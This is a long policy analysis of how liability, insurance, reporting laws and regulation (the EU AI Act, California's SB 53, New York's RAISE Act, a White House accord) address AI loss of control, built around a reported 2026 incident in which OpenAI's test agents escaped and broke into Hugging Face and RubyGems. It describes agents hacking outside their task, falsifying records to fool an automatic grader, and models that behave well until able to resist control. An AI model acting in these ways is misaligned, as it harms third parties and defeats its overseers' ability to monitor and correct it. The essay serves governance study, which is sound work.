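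*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two are related. If a safeguard against extinction also reduced the chance of a $10 billion accident by 15 percentage points, it would save the insurer an expected $1.5 billion. That would cover the safeguard's cost, so reducing the risk of extinction would require no extra spending.

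Liability and insurance could plausibly work without a regulator for agents that break out of test environments, because the same weaknesses could lead to small or large disasters. This is much less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control, because such a system would cause no early accidents for insurers to learn from or for the juries in Weil's proposal to punish.

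### The nuclear model

A nuclear power company could also cause more damage than its assets would cover. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to compensate victims for damage above that amount. Because operators pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

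AI companies could set up a similar fund, but it would be far too small for the worst cases. If six developers worth $1 trillion each pledged everything they owned, they would cover 6% of a $100 trillion loss.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. In principle, this would solve the incentive problem. If the premium equalled the expected loss, buying the $1 billion safeguard would reduce the premium by $100 billion. A company with a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe would owe $1 trillion, twice its value, and would have to reduce the risk or stop.

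The premium would be hard to set. If officials thought the risk was 0.1% instead of 1%, they would charge $100 billion, and the company might carry on. To estimate the risk more accurately, they would have to inspect the company, judge its safeguards and revise their estimate with each new model, which is much of what a regulator does. They would also face political pressure to charge too little, and too low a premium would subsidize dangerous work.

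The nuclear precedent doesn't show that insurance can replace a regulator either, because a federal commission licenses and inspects American reactors. A state can use the premiums it has collected to compensate people for a terrible accident, but not for human extinction.

### Who pays for the Hugging Face break-in?

Liability depends on a victim who is willing to sue, and Hugging Face was not. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that the company instead partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

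At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said the principle for such cases should be "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Taken literally, this is strict liability. But the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced the next day with the Democrat Chris Murphy, requires some fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A developer with reasonable safeguards could therefore avoid liability for damage its agent caused.

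Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might already apply to AI agents. He still wanted new legislation because he expected confusing court decisions without it. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose known losses were exposed data and the cost of cleaning up.

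Ohm also observed that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in, they would read like a criminal indictment. Intent is the obstacle to prosecution. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current law for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks the excuse will eventually stop working, since a company that has seen several such attacks can hardly claim not to know that its agents might do it again.

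Slabe proposes a new offence that does not depend on what an AI system intended. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's system caused serious harm, and the company would be guilty unless it could prove it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence would also cover systems that a company uses only internally. Britain already has a similar offence for large organisations that fail to prevent fraud. The threat of a conviction might influence executives who would not worry about a fine, but prosecutors, too, can act only after the harm has occurred.

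### The lawsuits in California

On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. LASST accuses the company of violating California's computer-access law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. It is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access rather than money.

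A California law that took effect in January 2026 should help LASST, because it prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). But removing this defence does not prove that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. Either may be hard to prove, because OpenAI took nearly a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

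LASST must also explain why it can sue, since it was not hacked itself. It relies on California's unfair competition law and says that responding to the incident diverted its staff and resources. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI has also pointed to its published investigation, its slower pace of development and the model it decided not to release. Those are better arguments against an order restricting its future conduct than against the claim that it broke the law in July.

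California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a stronger kind of case on 16 November, one in which the state does not need to show that it was hacked. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* covered the filing. OpenAI was still contesting LASST's suit in November.

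The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. It says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the most important demand in both suits is for an order that changes how OpenAI works. If the judges grant such an order, they will have to decide which safeguards are adequate and check that OpenAI keeps them in place, without a regulator's technical staff.

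### Which losses liability can govern

Shavell argued that liability tends to work better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and worse when companies cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so whether liability could replace a regulator depends on the kind of loss.

Liability can do a good deal about accidents that a company can afford, including some very serious ones, when victims can trace the harm and are willing to sue. A company worth $500 billion could pay for an event at Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control more than 350 times over. Strict liability and compulsory insurance could give companies strong reasons to avoid harm on this scale, so premise 5 is weak for such cases.

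The incentive liability creates weakens as the possible damage approaches the company's whole value, and beyond that point a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra. Liability therefore cannot prevent permanent loss of control, except where precautions against smaller accidents happen to prevent it too. It also cannot prevent most passive loss of control, because if thousands of organisations gradually hand their decisions to AI, there may be no single act for which a court could hold a developer responsible.

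## Where is loss of control already written into law?

The European Union, California and New York have passed rules for frontier AI that apply before a disaster happens, and officials in all three places list loss of control among the dangers. That doesn't show how much the rules require of a company. The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of these rules.

### The Bletchley Declaration

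Governments made their first broad joint statement on loss of control in November 2023, at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight governments signed it, including China and the United States, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens mostly with the benefits of AI. In a later passage, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the signatories accept that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They add that these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

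The last few words of the phrase point to misalignment. The UK government left them out of its press release, which mentions only "unintended issues of control of frontier AI", wording that could also cover an ordinary malfunction.

The declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories accepted a cautious version of premise 1 (risks "may arise") and part of premise 2, but took no position on whether companies or courts could manage the problem.

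### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The Bletchley phrase soon found its way into legislation. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, repeats it almost word for word and adds the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals explain what a law is for, but they impose no duties. The binding articles refer instead to "systemic risk", which has a long definition with three parts:

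- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant effect on the EU market, either because a model is so widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

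The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which can be dangerous before anyone knows what it will be fitted to. The article also notes that systemic risk can depend on a model's autonomy and access to tools.

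The definition suits a model that thousands of businesses use, but it is less suited to a research model that never leaves its developer, because that model has no value chain for a risk to spread along.

### What a company has to do

The Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides more, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter. The chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's binding duties. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

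According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that signs the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives starting a large training run and releasing a new model as examples of decisions that call for the full process of assessing and mitigating risk. The company first identifies how the model might escape oversight, for instance by deceiving its monitors. It then analyses how likely and how severe each possibility is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it improves its safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, it sends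 the EU's AI Office a report on what it found and did.

Finally, the company reports serious incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The company proposes what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify its choice to the AI Office. This is probably unavoidable while nobody can measure the risk of losing control, but it means two companies could follow the code faithfully and accept quite different risks.

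Bengio worked on the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel, helped to draft the code, and sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The official texts agree partly because the same people worked on them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission, which the office is part of, included loss of control in its list of risks that companies must address.

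The office can demand information, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a risk. Lawyers disagree about whether it can go further. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models in the European market and can impose nothing beyond fines. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act supports Soares, because Article 93 lets the office make such requests and Article 101 allows it to fine a company that does not comply.

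Fines for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a higher maximum of 7% of turnover, but that figure applies to violations of other parts of the Act.

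Recalling a model has no effect if the company never sold it. For a research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, the useful powers are fines and demands for better safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

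The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant its test to take place in such conditions. The drafters do not seem to have considered a laboratory test that turns into a real attack because the model escapes.

The Commission told Soares that the duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. It told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October an official gave a narrower answer in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging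 Face.

Companies are supposed to assess and reduce the risk of an escape in advance. Under the October answer, their duty would begin only with the escape, which is too late. Article 55 gives some support to the Commission's broader reading because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market.

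The two models in the July attack may therefore differ in legal status. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, so the Commission can argue fairly easily that OpenAI owed duties for it. That argument is harder to make for the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each case separately does not give companies legal certainty. If the exemption covers such incidents, he said, the Act needs updating. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute disagreed that the exemption covers them and said the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an agent operating in the real world. His conclusion makes sense as policy, but a court would still need a basis for it in the Act's text.

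### The planned EU investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI also filed a formal incident report about the Hugging Face incident, but not about an earlier one involving RubyGems, an online library of software for programmers. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May, and said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ* reports that the site's operators stopped accepting new accounts while they dealt with the consequences.

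Soares's claim that the Act required the missing report goes further than the evidence. Companies must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

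In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough, and Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

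The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which suggests that the Commission will rely on its broader reading of the Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was studying the answers. The Commission has not fined either company. It may have to decide whether it can punish conduct from July, a few weeks before its powers began.

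### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a company that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model that the law does not cover. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model.

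The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
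4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Loss of control appears by name only in the third category, and the law does not define it. The second category covers it indirectly through *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Another is a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

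The $1 billion figure is close to the $1.4 billion threshold at which Stix and colleagues count an event as loss of control. The third category instead depends on whether anyone is hurt. One injury is enough, even if the developer switches the model off a minute later, and an escape that nobody can reverse does not count until someone is injured.

SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU AI Act does. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. But developers decide what their own frameworks require, and no official has to approve them. The attorney general can seek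 up to $1 million for each violation.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) compares the attack on Hugging Face with each of the four categories and concludes that California law arguably did not require a report.

The first and third categories do not apply because nobody was hurt. The second comes closer because OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is the conduct the law describes. However, the known damage was far below $1 billion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lost equity is not property damage, so a fall in a company's share price would not count toward that total.

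The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought they might have, or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the harm was limited.

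A report was probably not compulsory in July, but evidence that came out in August would have given California a slightly better argument for requiring one. The agents' falsified records look like deception, though the ones that outside investigators saw were meant to fool the automatic grader, which is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI would also find it harder to deny an increased risk after calling the attack a warning shot.

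A single injury is enough to require disclosure under the law's first and third categories, the second requires harm that has actually happened, and the fourth, deception, requires no harm. Booth oversimplified these rules by writing that California and New York require disclosure only when an incident *risks* more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary omits the deception category, the only one that might have applied to OpenAI. Booth's broader point is still right, because a serious attack on another company can fall outside the law.

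The public would have learned little even from a compulsory report. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The public has no right to see it, although the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Arnold and Llerena also object that the duty applies only after a developer has established deception or increased risk, which is what reports are meant to help uncover.

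Faster reporting would not have helped much either. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack two days after tracing it to its own agents, well within California's 15-day limit and the EU code's five-day limit. The longer delay was the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Better monitoring could shorten that delay but a reporting deadline cannot, which is a reason to prefer rules about safeguards to rules about disclosure alone.

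### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it could not have applied to the July attack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four categories as California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, starting when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

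An earlier version of the bill was broader. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the bill, said that this version would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* largely supports his first claim. The earlier text covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls, and both happened in July. The event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that, but it would have had much less to dispute than under the final version.

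A broad definition has a drawback too. If every unrequested action counted, companies that launch thousands of agents at a time might send regulators more reports than anyone could read. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports simple and allowing more time for less urgent ones.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's official guidance describes loss of control more dramatically than any of these statutes. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

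China's binding rules have mostly been aimed at risks other than loss of control. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and they exempt models that are developed but not offered to the public. A Chinese developer that lost control of an unreleased research model might therefore fall outside the measures, much as OpenAI might fall outside the EU's Act. China does require incident reporting for general-purpose AI, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that the EU was the only other jurisdiction to do so as of July 2025.

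The UK hosted the Bletchley summit but has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, including self-replication. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and it cannot demand a model or block a release. This voluntary arrangement has let the UK build expertise quickly without waiting for a law, but it depends on companies continuing to cooperate when the results are inconvenient.

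### How the regimes compare

| | Is loss of control named? | Does the rule reach internal use? | Who can compel action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In the code of practice; the Act's binding articles refer to systemic risk | Disputed | The Commission, through its AI Office, can demand information and safeguards, seek a recall and impose fines |
| California | Yes, in the statute, but without a definition | Yes, through published frameworks and regular summaries | The attorney general can sue for penalties |
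| New York (from 2027) | Yes, in the same words as California | Yes, in much the same way | The attorney general can sue for penalties |
| China | Yes, in guidance | The 2023 measures exempt models not offered to the public | Regulators can act against public services, but not on the basis of the guidance alone |
| UK | In the Bletchley Declaration | Only if a company agrees to testing | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier AI |

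The EU's regulator has the strongest powers, but its authority over internal testing is in doubt. California's law clearly covers internal use, but it mainly requires companies to describe their precautions and follow them. Neither approach would necessarily have stopped OpenAI from running its test in July.

The American statutes also do little to address passive loss of control, because they count only harm from a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include a gradual handover of decisions to AI, but the duties fall on model developers, who have limited influence over how much their customers come to rely on the models.

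None of these laws includes the requirement Bengio wants, that a developer prove a system is safe before training it. New York's law comes closest in form, because it bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but the company doesn't have to show that it can control the model.

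## How much government action does the argument support?

Most of the frontier AI rules now in force require companies to assess the danger and describe their precautions. Proposals for further action range from voluntary audits to a ban on superintelligence. Premise 6, that governments can reduce the risk without sacrificing too much, may be true of some of these measures and false of others. An audit is cheap, so it is worth having even if it reduces the risk only slightly. A ban would give up much of what better AI could do for people, so it is justified only if the chance of disaster is high and there is good reason to think the ban would prevent it.

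### Company controls and outside audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says that companies with frontier models should have four layers of protection:

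1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the internal and external reports.

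The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

A person can support all this while accepting only the first two premises of the argument for regulation, that loss of control is possible and that companies cannot yet rule it out. Someone who thinks companies already have good reason to be careful would see the accord as describing good management.

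The four layers address some of what went wrong at OpenAI. If a team had been responsible for following up on the warning signs that staff noticed in May, and a board committee had heard about them, OpenAI might have stopped the tests in time.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, largely welcomes the accord. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them. Companies can also choose their own auditors, which Cato prefers to having the government license auditors. But Cato asks who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects the company from legal action, and whether the penalty for failure would be a fine or exclusion from the market. It is also unclear what happens if a new company never signs. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard for the whole industry, but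 that could take years.

A more basic weakness is that the audit reports go to the company's own board. Companies that would be careful if they trusted each other need to know what their rivals are doing, and they can't learn that from audits that only the rivals read. A company that chooses its auditor can also choose a lenient one. Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades. He would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards. Publishing a summary of each audit would be another easy improvement.

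### Compulsory testing and incident reports

A law would also bind companies that never signed the accord. In September 2026, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). It wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. The timing suited OpenAI, because a Senate subcommittee had just begun to examine the Hugging Face attack, but the company had asked for federal rules before the attack. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analysed a blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June.

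Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory testing a year earlier in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The developer of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

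The bill would require a company to submit to the tests but would let it release a model that did badly in them. Its main purpose is to collect evidence for later decisions, so supporting it requires only a mild version of premise 3, that it is reasonable to act before there is proof. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might support the bill in the hope that the tests will show this. Lorica, who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely and is wary of new regulation, supports incident reporting and giving independent evaluators access to internal models.

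The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, including cases where a system breaks its operators' rules or acts beyond the scope they intended. The unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent would qualify, although Stix and colleagues treat it as a mere deviation. Such a broad definition does little harm in a law that only specifies what officials should test for, but it would be much more dangerous in a law that let them shut systems down.

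The ban on release would not affect a model that a company keeps to itself. The duty to take part is broader. It covers developers that have taken steps to start a training run, so officials could at least ask about an unreleased research model. The bill contains no duty to report incidents, unlike the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that that act would also make frontier companies publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and submit to review by independent verification organisations.

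Critics of compulsory testing doubt that officials could do it well. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the US agency enforcing export controls on AI chips has too little money and outdated computers, even though both parties support its work. Congress could neglect an AI testing agency in the same way. However, Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes have hired capable staff.

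Compulsory testing is better at finding danger than at ruling it out, because a failed test reveals a problem, but even a well-staffed agency could not fully trust good results from models that recognise when they are being tested. Testing is therefore a reasonable way to gather information, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof of safety.

A federal law could also weaken existing rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company might welcome a federal law that replaced stricter ones in California or New York. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections than the federal one, but a week later she had not published the text.

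Neither bill has become law. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against burdensome rules, and Trump dismissed the need for them. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were also discussing a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions from developers and send government auditors to test their products. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

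### Licences or private auditors?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to train or release a model, and officials can refuse. Licensing goes well beyond compulsory testing, and the case for it depends on almost every step of the argument. If courts and insurance could make companies careful enough, a licence would add cost for little benefit. And if uncertainty were no reason to act, officials would have no grounds to refuse a model that had not yet caused harm.

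Premise 2 supports licensing but also complicates it. If nobody can show that an advanced system is controllable, a licensing office that insists on proof has to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban. If it accepts weaker evidence, the licence may reassure the public more than it should. The office could start with precautions that inspectors can check, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, and raise its requirements as the science improves. Lorica considers security requirements of this kind the least controversial proposals. They would be useful, but they fall well short of the proof of safety that Bengio wants.

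Ball accepts that researchers do not fully understand AI systems or know how to control them, and he thinks they may never solve the problem perfectly. He also thinks leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work. But he opposes licensing, arguing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks are too varied for one office to handle and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that so many people use.

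Ball also worries about regulatory capture. Officials who know less than the companies they regulate tend to defer to them, even if nobody is corrupt. He thinks pressure would come from outside the AI industry too. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and a single licensing office would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. The office could end up too lenient towards dangerous research and too strict with a harmless product that competes with lawyers.

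The US government's voluntary testing framework suggests how leading AI companies could gain an advantage over smaller ones. The White House met leading developers about the framework in August 2026 but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A small developer cannot easily prepare for rules it has not seen. This is a nuisance in a voluntary system, but it could keep the developer out of the market if licensing were compulsory.

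Ball would give much of the regulator's work to competing private bodies:

1. The government licenses several private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. AI developers may choose to join one, which sets safety standards and audits them every year.
3. Developers that meet the standards get protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.
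4. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The government can withdraw an organisation's licence if it ignores violations.

Ball hopes that competition among auditors will keep costs down and encourage better ways to test and monitor AI, but it could also lead companies to pick the most lenient auditor. He relies on the government to catch auditors who are too lenient, which requires some of the expertise he doubts it has.

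The scheme is also a poor fit for loss of control, because it offers companies protection from lawsuits over *misuse*. Ball says that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, its developer should probably be liable. So a company with a dangerous research model and few customers would have little reason to join. Large companies with millions of customers might accept audits of their internal models to get the protection.

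Private auditors could be more useful if they had a legal right to see what they need. METR's examination of Anthropic depended on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic dropped one of the planned checks midway. A law could require access without making officials do the technical work or decide which models may exist. This seems a better next step than licensing, which would require evidence that is still missing.

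### Regulating companies instead of models

Any compulsory system has to define whom it covers. California's law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds soon stop identifying the most capable models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before it answered, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less computing power than the usual threshold.

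It is also hard to calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold. If a company uses one model to write training material for another, it is unclear whether the computing power used for the writing should count. The same is true of failed training runs that the company has to restart. Companies could use this ambiguity to stay just below the limit, and officials would then have to inspect their training records to detect this.

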